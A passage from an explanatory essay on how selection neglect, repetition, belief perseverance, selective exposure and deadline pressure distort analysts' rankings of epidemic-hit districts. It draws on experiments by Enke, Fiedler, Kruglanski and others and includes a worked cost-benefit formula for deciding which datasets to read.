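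Legal arguments do not come with a formula for the right correction, so participants who under-corrected may simply have found the problem hard. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed a task in which the exact correction takes one line of arithmetic. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. The task had four steps:

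1. The participant saw one of the six numbers.
2. The participant guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. The computer showed more of the numbers, selecting them to fit the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every number over 100, and added lower ones only if it needed them to reach a minimum of three.
4. The participant estimated the average and earned more for a closer estimate.

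In one round, participants first saw 150, and nearly everyone guesses "above" after a number like that. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 and left out the other two numbers. Under the rule, the two hidden numbers must be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Someone who averages only the four visible numbers gets 130.

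The 74 participants who faced this selection gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between the two. A comparison group of 38 people saw the same numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, and their estimates averaged 109.8, so they could evidently do the arithmetic. The first group knew how the computer selected the numbers, because Enke required them to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting.

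Enke converts such estimates to a scale on which 0 means full correction for the missing numbers and 1 means none. The average across all rounds was 0.49, but few participants consistently made half of the necessary correction. About half of the participants followed a recognisable rule in at least three of their eight estimates, and 87% of these either corrected exactly or ignored the missing numbers completely. An average under-correction can therefore come from a mix of people who correct fully and people who do not correct at all.

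To find out why so many ignored the missing numbers, Enke ran further versions of the task. The results suggest that for many people the missing numbers never came to mind:

- When the computer chose which numbers to show at random, nobody had to reason about selection. They only had to count each hidden number as 100, the average of all possible numbers. Participants neglected the hidden numbers about as much as before.
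- When the visible numbers were easier to average, or fewer, neglect fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale, although the hidden numbers were just as easy to work out.
- When a hint on the screen reminded participants to pay attention to the numbers they could not see, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30. The median fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Almost 80% of participants answered correctly when Enke later asked for the average of numbers above or below 100. People who first completed six practice rounds and learned the true average after each were no better at correcting in later rounds. But some neglect remained after the hint, so some participants probably did struggle with the logic of the correction.

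These experiments show that a person can know about a gap, pass a test on it and still leave it out of the calculation. An analyst who writes a footnote about four missing districts may have sorted the spreadsheet an hour earlier without thinking of them. The effect of complexity is discouraging for crisis work, because combining a dozen untidy files takes far more attention than averaging four numbers. However, Enke's participants had no colleagues to remind them and took less than a minute per estimate on average.

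At work, other people's good judgement often skews the data. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others' investments. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors turn down bad projects, so nobody sees those projects fail, and the visible results look better than a typical project's would. A similar problem could arise if experienced aid teams work only where they expect to succeed and headquarters judges a method by their reports.

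### Noticing the influence without removing it

Thinking of the bias at the right moment does not always help. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler uses "metacognitive myopia" to describe how people respond well to the information in front of them but take its validity for granted. The review *Metacognitive Myopia* divides the problem into poor monitoring, where people fail to check how the information reached them, and poor control, where they cannot stop it from influencing them. A warning should help with monitoring, but if the difficulty is control, people may still be unable to act on the warning.

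In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had 84 people listen to a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The recording repeated some of the applicants' good and bad points in slightly different words.

| Applicant | Separate good points | Separate bad points | Good points heard, with repeats | Bad points heard, with repeats |
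|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If each point is counted once, D is the best applicant, followed by C, B and A. A listener who counts every repetition as new evidence would put B first and C last. Fiedler and colleagues warned one of two groups not to let the repetitions mislead them. They report that the warned participants still failed to correct for repetition, but in their discussion they write more cautiously that repetition "sometimes" had a strong influence on these participants.

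In an earlier stock-market game that Fiedler and colleagues describe, participants estimated how often each of ten shares had been among the day's winners. On some days they watched two television programmes that both announced the same winners. Participants judged shares more successful when their wins were repeated, and a warning did not remove the effect. Crisis staff face a similar problem when one clinic's figures reach them through a ministry bulletin, an agency map and a news report.

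Fiedler and colleagues argue that people cannot deliberately stop their memory from learning from repetition. They can adjust their judgement afterwards, but they would need to know how much the repetitions had contributed to it, which they cannot measure directly. The analyst can at least look for B's coverage. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the repeated remarks came from a flatmate who wanted to manipulate the choice. Participants then corrected for the repetition, but the researchers considered the correction superficial.

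Training has not solved the problem so far. *Metacognitive myopia in change detection* describes training that ten scientists from seven institutions designed to improve people's judgements of change. The training significantly improved judgements but did not eliminate the errors. Pairs also have difficulty. In *Dyadic judgments based on conflicting samples*, Fiedler, Krüger, Koch and Kutzner (2020) found that partners' joint judgements leaned towards the conclusions of invalid samples. They attribute this to the partners' tendency to treat each other as equals even when one had worse information.

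Some people notice that an unreliable source is influencing them and let it happen. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants knew that certain sources were right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss in a choice between two options, but these sources still swayed them. Participants were aware of this, and correctly reported a stronger influence when more of the unreliable sources favoured their choice. The bias did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have thought it wasn't worth the effort to resist.

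Jurors who are told to ignore evidence may have a different reason for not correcting their conclusions. If they believe the evidence is true, they may see no point in forgetting it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that many experiments have found jurors unable or unwilling to ignore evidence that a judge has excluded. In a University of Chicago study in the 1950s, mock jurors who learned that the defendant was insured awarded more money when the judge told them to disregard this than when nobody objected to it. An analyst may likewise see no point in setting aside flawed counts that seem to be the only numbers available, especially with a minister waiting for a ranking.

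### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The analyst may also learn about the data bias too late, after drawing a conclusion from the data. *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024) summarises a well-known experiment published by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard in 1975. The experimenters told people that they had done well or badly on an unfamiliar task, and later explained that this feedback was false. People who had received good feedback still rated their ability more highly than those who had received bad feedback. Observers who had only watched someone else receive the feedback also kept their first impressions. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

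A common explanation is that evidence prompts people to think of other reasons for the same conclusion. Someone who is told they did well may remember other occasions on which they showed the same talent, and they still have those memories after the feedback is withdrawn. An analyst who sees a high count in district A might recall that A has a busy market and a border crossing. When a colleague later points out that A only looks worst because its clinics report so thoroughly, the market and the border crossing still seem like good reasons to worry about A.

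Research on the "continued influence effect" has found something similar with news reports. Participants might read that terrorists caused a plane crash, and later that this was wrong. Hayes and colleagues explain that people often still use the original cause when they answer questions about the event. The effect is much smaller if the correction supplies another cause, such as a faulty fuel tank. This suggests that telling the analyst "the counts are unreliable" is a poor correction. "A's count is high because A has the only working laboratory" would probably work better, because it explains the number that made A look bad.

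Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang tested warnings against this effect in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). A specific warning, which explained the effect in detail before people read the story, made them rely less on the retracted information. A general reminder that the media do not always check their facts was less effective. Combining the specific warning with an alternative explanation reduced this reliance further but did not eliminate it, even though people knew about the bias in their own thinking as well as the faulty information.

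People may also correct a belief without correcting what they based on it. Gilbert and Osborne, in *Thinking Backward*, studied people who formed an impression of someone while their attention was on another task. Such people often fail to allow for circumstances, such as an embarrassing topic of conversation that makes the person seem anxious. Once they had time to think, they could sometimes correct the impression, but they still failed to correct further inferences they had drawn from it. If an analyst has used a ranking to choose delivery routes and book vehicles, correcting the ranking does not automatically correct the routes.

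### When people discount biased data, and when they overdo it

Hayes and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a pessimistic conclusion. Their participants saw a sample of animals that shared a newly discovered property and judged which other animals would have it too. The right inference depends on the sampling method. If explorers tested only birds for an enzyme and found it, the absence of other animals from the sample is no evidence that they lack it. If the explorers started with all animals known to have the enzyme, and every one was a bird, other animals probably lack it.

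In the first of three experiments, participants adjusted their inferences to how the sample had been collected, whether they learned this before or after seeing the animals. In the other two, the researchers gave participants one account of the sampling, then withdrew it and gave the opposite one, and participants based their inferences on the corrected account. They could reinterpret data they had already seen, which is what the analyst needs to do.

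An earlier study by some of the same researchers was less encouraging, as information about sampling had much less effect if it came after the data. That study used unfamiliar material, such as small rocks from an invented planet, while Hayes and colleagues used familiar animals and explained what had caused the selection. Late information also changed people's judgements in an experiment by David Lagnado and Nigel Harvey, which Hayes and colleagues cite. Mock jurors heard that a neighbour had seen the suspect near the crime scene, and they lowered their estimates of the suspect's guilt when they then heard that the neighbour had a long-standing grudge against the suspect.

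Participants seem to have succeeded because a grudge or a birds-only expedition makes it obvious which way to correct, and they did not need a precise figure. In the animal task, they only had to become more or less willing to extend a property to other animals. Participants in both experiments also had no decision of their own to defend. Under-reporting in district B has an equally clear direction, so people should find it easy to raise their estimate for B somewhat. Raising it far enough to change the ranking is harder, and neither experiment tested whether people make corrections of that kind.

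People can also correct too much. After thinking about kindness, people tend to judge a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) note that such influences can also push a judgement in the opposite direction. Wilson and Brekke, quoted by Econlib, link this reversal to awareness. In the studies they describe, people who realised that an arbitrary event had made them think about kindness often rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

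Overcorrection could do damage in an epidemic. Suppose B's coverage is actually 60%, but the analyst has heard alarming stories and assumes 20%. The analyst estimates 200 cases in B when the true figure is about 67, and sends most of the beds to the less affected district. An analyst who ignored the under-reporting would have ranked the two districts correctly. People might also overcorrect by dismissing a dataset because it has gaps and relying instead on their impressions, which may have larger gaps.

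Econlib suggests that economists would probably take a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence that people are rational, presumably because errors in both directions cancel out and leave people right on average. But within each kind of problem, the errors seem to go mostly in one direction. People overcorrected for arbitrary thoughts they had noticed, whereas participants in the studies by Brenner and colleagues and by Enke consistently gave too little weight to evidence they could not see. Overcorrecting for a passing thought does not offset giving too little weight to a district that is missing from a map.

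### How an uncorrected ranking becomes a position to defend

Once the analyst has ranked the districts, the search for more information starts from that preliminary decision. Through selective exposure, the analyst may then favor information that supports the ranking and miss any errors in it.

Researchers often explain selective exposure with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and try to reduce the discomfort. After a decision, information against the chosen option conflicts with having chosen it. People can reduce the conflict by changing the decision, but it is often easier to look for supporting information and avoid the rest. The theory predicts more bias among people who feel committed to their decision, and Hart and colleagues found this in their meta-analysis.

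Knowing about a data bias can itself cause dissonance, for example when an analyst has ranked A first but knows that four districts are missing from the data. The analyst could resolve the conflict by finding out about the four districts. More figures on A would also relieve the discomfort, because they make the ranking feel better supported. A footnote about the missing districts might relieve it too, if writing it makes the analyst feel they have dealt with the problem. Awareness of data bias could therefore even increase selective exposure, though this explanation is speculative.

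Confidence is another possible explanation. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), Max Rollwage, Stephen Fleming and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, said how confident they were, then saw more moving dots and judged again. When people were highly confident in their first judgement, their brains processed further evidence for it more strongly and barely processed evidence against it. People have no reason to defend a view about dots, so this bias does not seem to depend on wishful thinking or pride.

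This appears to contradict the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, in which people who lacked confidence showed more selective exposure than confident ones. But participants in the dot experiment could not choose what to look at, so their results concern how people weigh evidence, not how they search for it. An unsure analyst may look for reassurance about A, while a confident one may be willing to open a report on B but give it little weight. If so, making people less sure of their ranking would not be enough to protect them from confirmation bias.

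Skewed data could produce the confidence in the first place, since Brenner and colleagues' participants were slightly more confident when they saw one-sided evidence. The link from skewed data to high confidence comes from experiments on legal disputes, while the link from high confidence to a weak response to opposing evidence comes from separate experiments on moving dots. The two could plausibly combine in a crisis, but these experiments did not test the whole sequence.

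In *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (2021), Rollwage and Fleming used simulations to show that giving less weight to opposing evidence can improve decisions, provided people are confident mainly when they are right. Such people protect their good decisions from misleading evidence and remain open to changing bad ones. Skewed data undermines this condition because an analyst who is not thinking about coverage will find 60 reports from A against 40 from B equally convincing whether B records every case or only one in five.

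## What time pressure does to the search for information

A deadline can change an analyst's search in three ways. The analyst may request fewer reports (less search), request a more lopsided mix of reports (narrower search), or settle on the ranking while there is still time to check it (earlier closure). Suppose an analyst with a free day would read ten reports that support the ranking and six that oppose it. An analyst who reads five and three before a noon deadline has searched less, but the share of supporting reports is still 62.5%. Reading seven and one would be a narrower search. An analyst who has read five and three by eleven and spends the last hour formatting the map has closed the question early.

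Researchers usually measure selective exposure by subtracting the number of opposing items a person reads from the number of supporting ones. If a deadline makes an analyst read half as many of each, a surplus of four supporting items falls to two. The deadline could therefore seem to reduce the bias, even though the proportion of supporting items hasn't changed.

### Less search

*I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!* (Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that people look up less information when they are hurried. Students in Heidelberg and Hamburg chose between two ways of sharing money with another participant. One option paid the chooser €8 and the other €5. Question marks hid the other participant's payoffs, but the chooser could reveal them for free by clicking a button.

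Without a time limit, 44 of 76 students (58%) clicked the button. With an eight-second limit and a €1 fine for exceeding it, 35 of 136 (26%) clicked the button. The researchers assigned whole sessions to one condition, so differences between sessions could have contributed to the gap. But they found a similar drop, from 73% to 38%, when they repeated the experiment online with British participants.

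Time pressure seems to have changed decisions mainly by reducing the search for information. When the amounts were hidden, the share of students who took the €8 rose from 66% to 87% under the time limit. Other students could see all the amounts from the start, including that the €8 option left the other person with €2 instead of €5. Among them, 53% took the €8 without a time limit and 59% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

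Jarke-Neuert and Lohse first suspected that the deadline gave people an excuse not to find out whether they were hurting someone. To test this, they let some of the online participants see the other person's payments but made them choose whether to look at their own. People don't need an excuse to ignore their own pay, yet the share who looked still fell under the deadline, from 67% to 29%. The researchers conclude that hurried people avoid information that might reveal a conflict they have no time to resolve. Most of those who did not look chose the option that was better for the other person, so they relied largely on the numbers they could see, much as people did in Enke's task. An analyst with an hour left might avoid asking about a silent district for the same reason, because the answer could force them to reconsider the ranking.

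These participants had a few seconds, small sums at stake and no earlier decision to defend. The experiment is good evidence that time pressure makes people search less, but no evidence that it makes them favour one side.

### Narrower search

Limits on how much people may read seem to make their search more one-sided. *Selective exposure to information* (Fischer, Jonas and colleagues, 2005) reports four experiments on such limits. In the first, a cap on the number of items people could request increased their preference for items that supported their view. The second had no cap, but a cue suggesting that information was scarce had the same effect. From the last two experiments, the researchers concluded that people choose the items they expect to be of the highest quality, and that they expect supporting items to be better. A limit strengthens this tendency.

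A small difference in expected quality can have a large effect when the limit is tight. Suppose that an analyst scores ten reports by how useful they look. The five supporting reports get 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 points, and the five opposing ones get 15 points less each (75, 65, 55, 45 and 35). The analyst then reads the highest-scoring reports that time allows:

| Reports the analyst has time for | Supporting | Opposing | Share supporting |
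|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The analyst's opinion of the reports is the same in every row. It does no harm when there is enough time, but when there is time for only two reports, the analyst reads none from the other side.

Someone who has good grounds for thinking that district A is worst hit should expect supporting reports to be right more often than conflicting ones. But an analyst with skewed data got this confidence from the skewed data. If the analyst uses it to judge the quality of new reports, they will discount the ones that could correct the original error.

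Limiting how many reports people can read is different from giving them fewer to choose from. In *Selective exposure and information quantity*, Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that people offered ten pieces of information systematically preferred those that supported their decision. They argue that the number of items offered helps explain why other studies have found a preference for opposing information. A deadline normally reduces the time for reading but not the number of reports available, so the experiments that limited reading seem the better guide to the effects of time pressure.

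Unlike the two earlier sets of experiments, *The role of information-processing capacity and goals in attitude-congruent selective exposure effects* (2007) used time pressure. In its first experiment, all participants were under time pressure, and some also received a prompt that made expressing their attitudes a salient goal. Participants preferred information that agreed with their attitudes, and the prompt strengthened this preference. The second experiment varied both the prompt and the time pressure, and the preference was especially strong when the two were combined. In both experiments, people who chose more one-sidedly later showed more bias in what they paid attention to and remembered.

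A deadline may therefore be most harmful when people also have a position to express. The result does not establish that time pressure alone narrows a search. An analyst who must present and defend a ranking at noon has a deadline and a similar goal, although defending a professional judgement is not quite the same as expressing a personal attitude.

Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011) report in *The process of selective exposure* that confirmatory search weakens over time. If this holds in crisis work, a deadline might also make an analyst's search more one-sided by cutting off the later, more balanced part.

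### Closing the question early

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski's theory of the need for closure offers an explanation of why people stop searching for information before they have to. *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (Kruglanski, 2004) starts from the observation that a search has no natural end, because people could always learn more. But their time is limited, and a decision they know to be poorly informed feels like an unreliable basis for action. They resolve this by closing their minds, that is, by coming to feel that they know enough. Kruglanski regards this capacity as indispensable, though he devotes most of the book to the harm it does.

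The need for closure is the desire for definite knowledge on some issue. People differ in how strongly they generally feel it, but circumstances can also raise it. In a short statement of his work, *The Need for Closure*, Kruglanski lists time pressure, fatigue, noise and alcohol among the conditions that make information harder to process and so encourage closed-mindedness. With Donna Webster, in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), he divided its effects into two tendencies:

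- **Urgency** is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible. People "seize" on information that comes early.
- **Permanence** is the inclination to keep an answer for as long as possible. People "freeze" on the judgement they have made.

Kruglanski also distinguishes the need for any firm answer from the need for a particular one. His example of the first is a college admissions officer who wants to know an applicant's test score and doesn't mind whether it is high or low. A deadline creates this first kind of need. The minister wants a ranking by noon, and the analyst would be just as relieved to put B at the top as A.

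A need that favors no particular answer can still produce one-sided results, because of when it arises. Before the analyst has a view, urgency favors whatever data comes first, usually from the districts that report well. Once A is at the top, permanence leads the analyst to keep it there, even though the analyst may have had no initial preference for A. The theory explains how people with nothing to gain from a conclusion can come to defend it, and it predicts that a deadline does different damage before and after the preliminary decision.

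Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested an early version of the theory in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They studied three errors: giving too much weight to first impressions, judging people by ethnic stereotypes, and keeping estimates too close to an initial number. In each case, they argued, people become less aware of alternatives to their own judgement. They expected time pressure to worsen this and the prospect of an evaluation to reduce it. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports that three further experiments on first impressions strongly supported the same ideas.

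These tests concern how people use information they have already received, whereas the analyst must decide what to ask for. The findings could plausibly extend to that decision. Kruglanski and Webster write that seizing and freezing imply, at a minimum, that people process less information. But people can process less information without choosing it unfairly, and someone who has frozen on a ranking may simply stop reading. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* also argues that the need for closure can sometimes lead to more complex thinking.

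The workshop in The Hague only partly fits the theory. A need for closure that rises towards a deadline would explain why the analysts gave up on correcting the data at the end, but not why their efforts peaked shortly before. Kruglanski allows for this by noting that people often reopen a question when they clearly see the harm a wrong answer could do. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because it is compatible with both giving up and starting again.

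### Attention to the decision or to the information

A deadline might also make a search more one-sided by keeping people focused on the decision. *The Path or the Goal?* (Jonas, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2008) compared a focus on the decision with a focus on the information. None of its experiments used a deadline, but they varied other things that a deadline may affect.

In the most direct test, 77 students made a preliminary decision on whether health insurance should cover alternative medicine, then chose from twelve articles. The researchers reminded one group of its decision after every two articles and had a second group rate the quality of each article, as in the earlier Munich experiments. A third group did neither. Relative to the third group, reminders increased the preference for articles that supported the student's decision, and ratings reduced it. Students whose commitment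 to their decision grew more also searched more one-sidedly, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.29).

Rewarding people for being right increased their preference for supporting information in two experiments by Jonas and colleagues. In one, with 27 students, the researchers offered some of them five German marks (about $2.50) for correctly choosing the better of two countries for an investment. In a larger experiment with 81 people, the average surplus of supporting items was 0.74 with the reward and 0.21 without it.

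Part of that increase came from extra reading, since people requested an average of 3.40 items with the reward and 1.95 without. The averages imply that the rewarded group requested about 2.07 supporting and 1.33 opposing items, and the others about 1.08 and 0.87. So the reward led people to read more on both sides, while the supporting share rose from 55% to 61%. This effect is smaller than the surplus suggests, but telling an analyst how much depends on the right answer may still not produce a fairer search.

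In another experiment, the reward affected memory too. Students later had to recall which country various statements applied to. For statements that opposed their decision, students without a reward were right 68% of the time, compared with 52% for students with one. The reward made hardly any difference for supporting statements (46% without, 49% with). The analysis covered only about 30 students, after the researchers excluded several, including those who changed their decision.

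Charging for information had the opposite effect to rewarding a correct decision. Thirty-one people chose which of two films they wanted a free ticket for, and could then request summarised reviews. They requested 2.19 reviews on average when each cost half a mark, compared with 3.87 when reviews were free, and supporting reviews fell by more than opposing ones. Less search alone would explain some of this difference, since people who cut all their reading by the same proportion lose more of whichever kind they read most. In a further experiment, participants who had to write down why they wanted each item requested 0.62 more opposing than supporting items, whereas those who gave no reasons requested nearly equal numbers (a surplus of 0.08). Less search cannot explain this result, because reading less does not reverse a preference.

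A cap and a price both make information scarce, so it is hard to explain why the cap made people more one-sided and the price made them less so. Jonas and colleagues suggest that a price leads people to consider each item more carefully. A cap may encourage them to pick the few that look best. A deadline resembles a cap because the analyst has time for only three reports, but it also resembles a price because each report takes twenty minutes. These experiments therefore don't predict whether a deadline will make the analyst more or less one-sided. Much may depend on how the analyst thinks about the deadline. Asking "which three reports do I want?" could lead to a more one-sided choice than asking "is this report worth twenty minutes?"

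It is also hard to predict how a deadline affects the search through its effect on confidence. Fischer, Jonas and colleagues (2008) found in three studies that people searched more selectively after decisions framed as gains than after decisions framed as losses, because the gain decisions felt easier and left them more certain. If hurried people feel less sure of their choice, this suggests they would search more fairly. But Hart and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that people who lacked confidence showed more selective exposure, which suggests the reverse.

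### Deadlines in professional work

Experiments on professional tasks have produced mixed results. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) summarises three of them. Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag found that criminal investigators judging the reliability of witnesses were more likely to rely on their existing beliefs than on external information when under time pressure. Hernandez and Preston found more confirmation bias in legal judgements made under time pressure. Salman and colleagues, by contrast, found that time pressure did not significantly increase confirmatory strategies in software testing.

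The tasks differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Judging a witness means weighing evidence, while choosing what to test is a kind of search. A confirmatory test checks that a program does what its specification says, for example that it accepts a valid date. A tester who wants to find faults would also enter the 31st of February. If testers mostly write confirmatory tests even when they have plenty of time, a deadline can't raise the proportion much. Time pressure may also have no effect on this kind of search, and the null result deserves as much weight as the other two. Software testing is arguably closer to the analyst's situation, because the tester has to decide where to look.

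Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias but found signs of a decrease. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI system. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after three quarters of the time.

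The researchers analysed cases in which the expert and the AI system had erred in the same direction. They measured the gap between the expert's original estimate and the AI's, and the gap between the AI's estimate and the expert's final answer. Without the countdown, each ten-point increase in the first gap went with an increase of about 6.5 points in the second. With the countdown, the increase was 5.6 points. Under time pressure, initial agreement with the AI was therefore less strongly linked to a final answer close to its estimate. The researchers interpreted this as a reduction in confirmation bias, but they report no test of whether 6.5 and 5.6 differ by more than chance.

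Greater reliance on the AI system could also explain the drop more simply. An expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI estimate ends up 6.5 points away from it for every ten points of initial distance. If the same expert moves 44% of the way when hurried, the figure falls to 5.6, even though they treat advice the same whether or not it agrees with their own estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI system) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the experts' average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues themselves suggest that uncritical reliance on automation may have overshadowed confirmation bias.

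*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) also reports that hurried people rely on advice. In an experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to imaginary aliens. Those under time pressure followed wrong AI recommendations more often when the recommendation came before they made their own decision than under the other arrangements. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. The researchers compare a recommendation to an anchor, a starting point from which hurried people stop adjusting too soon.

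The two AI experiments suggest that hurried people rely on whatever answer is already available. The puzzle solvers relied on the recommendation. An analyst who has already ranked the districts has an answer available too, and if no adviser offers another, the same tendency would keep A at the top. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off in five-minute blocks and found that people who had worked under pressure behaved much the same after it was removed. If that applies to longer tasks, postponing the deadline at the last minute may not restore a careful search.

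### Is confirming search reasonable when delay costs lives?

The decision-maker in The Hague who said that "indecision kills" had a point. If patients die while an analyst reads, a short search may be the right one, and an observer who counts the unread reports will mistake good judgement for bias. A simple formula helps to separate what urgency can justify from what it cannot:

net value of reading a dataset = p × G − c

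Let p be the chance that the dataset rightly reverses the decision, G the gain if it does, and c the loss from the delay. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. G is 100, and p is 20% for an opposing dataset. For a supporting dataset, p is 2%, because its contents will occasionally contradict its summary.

| Cost of delay (c) | Opposing dataset (p = 0.2) | Supporting dataset (p = 0.02) |
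|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | −3 |
| 15 | 5 | −13 |
| 25 | −5 | −23 |

When the penalty for delay (c) is low, both datasets are worth reading. As it rises, the supporting dataset stops being worth reading at c = 2, and the opposing one at c = 20. Urgency can therefore justify reading less, but it never justifies reading only the supporting dataset. If anything, an analyst in a hurry should read a larger share of opposing material than one with plenty of time.

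The analyst can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. Each opposing dataset that fails to change the ranking makes it less likely that the next one will. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.04, the values at c = 5 are 15, 5 and −1, so the analyst should read two datasets and stop. At c = 12 the values are 8, −2 and −8, so the analyst should read only one. Under a deadline, the analyst should therefore drop datasets from the bottom of the list and read the rest in the same order.

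High stakes do not settle whether to keep reading either, because they raise both the gain from correcting a wrong ranking (G) and the harm from delay (c). If an hour's delay leads to 25 deaths but correcting a wrong ranking would save 1,000 lives, then spending an hour on an opposing dataset with a 0.2 chance of leading to that correction saves 0.2 × 1,000 − 25 = 175 lives on average. "Indecision kills" is a good reason to stop reading only if the delay would cause more deaths than reading would prevent on average.

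This argument assumes that the two datasets take equally long to obtain, but in a crisis they often don't. District A has a working laboratory that can be reached by telephone, while getting data from a silent district may take a day's journey. If the time needed counts as 1 for the supporting dataset and 25 for the opposing one, their net values are 1 and −5, and the analyst should read only the supporting one. This is the strongest argument for a one-sided search, but it depends on the difference in time, so it also gives the analyst a reason to look for quicker evidence on the other side. A call to a single clinic in the silent district might have only a 10% chance of rightly changing the ranking, but if its time counts as 3, its net value is 7.

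Supporting information can also be useful for purposes other than testing the decision, such as planning the work in district A or persuading a sceptical minister to release the money. The formula leaves out these benefits. An analyst can reasonably seek the data for such purposes, but would be wrong to then count it as a check on the ranking.

Another objection is that opposing information may wrongly reverse a decision. If a poor-quality dataset has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong ranking and a 16% chance of spoiling a right one, with equal stakes, its value at c = 5 is 20 − 16 − 5 = −1, so ignoring it would be sensible. But this does not make the supporting dataset any more valuable, and someone who trusts neither should act without reading either. The objection also requires people to judge quality fairly, and Fischer and colleagues found in 2005 that these judgments were biased.

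An analyst can often act first and read afterwards, although the formula implies a choice between the two. At c = 25 neither dataset is worth waiting for, so the analyst should send the ranking and read while crews load the vehicles. Reading then no longer delays anyone, and c might fall to 2. Correcting the ranking would now save less, say 60, because some supplies have already left. Reading the opposing dataset is still worth 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10, and reading the supporting one is worth −0.8. Reading after sending helps only if people remain willing to change the plan, and Hart and colleagues found no less bias when a decision was still reversible.

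### Expert intuition and the cost of changing one's mind

The psychologist Gary Klein offers a different defence of quick decisions. He studied fire commanders and other experienced people at work, and found that they seldom compare options. They recognise a situation as familiar, think of a response that has worked before, imagine carrying it out, and act if they see no problem. Asking such a person to read five reports against their first choice could waste time they don't have. Rosbach and colleagues describe the same view in medicine, where years of experience can make intuition useful for recognising patterns. But they also cite warnings from Paul Meehl and Daniel Kahneman that expert intuition is prone to systematic error.

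Klein and Kahneman had disagreed about expert intuition, but when they examined the question together in 2009, they agreed on much of it. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had a good chance to learn it. A fire commander sees many fires and soon finds out whether the water was in the right place. An epidemic analyst may see a handful of epidemics in a career and learn the outcome months later, possibly from the same clinics that under-reported. From such experience, an analyst may learn to rank reported cases very well without learning where the unreported cases are.

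Klein's account also gives less support to confirming search than it might seem to, because his commanders form expectations about what should happen next and reconsider when events violate them. A commander who expects water to subdue a kitchen fire, and sees that it doesn't, has noticed opposing evidence quickly, without having to read reports. The analyst could do something similar by asking what the silent districts should look like if A were worst hit, and checking one of them.

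Some researchers argue that resisting opposing evidence is reasonable because changing one's mind has drawbacks. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) describes a person who chooses the belief that maximises U − λD. U is what the person gains from holding the belief, whether because it fits the evidence or because it is pleasant or popular. D is the distance between the new belief and the old one, and λ sets how much that distance counts against the new belief.

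The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that A is worse hit than B. D is 0.20 if she becomes 95% sure, only 0.02 if she falls to 60%, and 0.34 if she falls to 30%, which would reverse the ranking. A large gain in confidence therefore counts as a large change, as a reversal does.

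In one of Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, a high penalty for changing beliefs did not always lead to a search for confirming evidence. A simulated person with a preferred conclusion chose between confirming evidence that would require a large change of belief and opposing evidence that would require a small one. When the penalty was low, the person chose the confirming evidence. Above a certain penalty, they switched to the opposing evidence because it would change their beliefs less. They never switched when the confirming evidence was also the evidence that required the smaller change. The researchers have yet to test the model on people.

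If reversing the ranking means rebooking vehicles, that is a real loss to the relief effort and belongs in G. If rebooking counts as 30 units, the opposing dataset is still worth 0.2 × 70 − 5 = 9. Embarrassment harms only the analyst, so it does not belong in G. If the analyst counts it anyway, as 80 units, the dataset seems to be worth 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1, and leaving it unread is reasonable from the analyst's point of view but not from the patients'.

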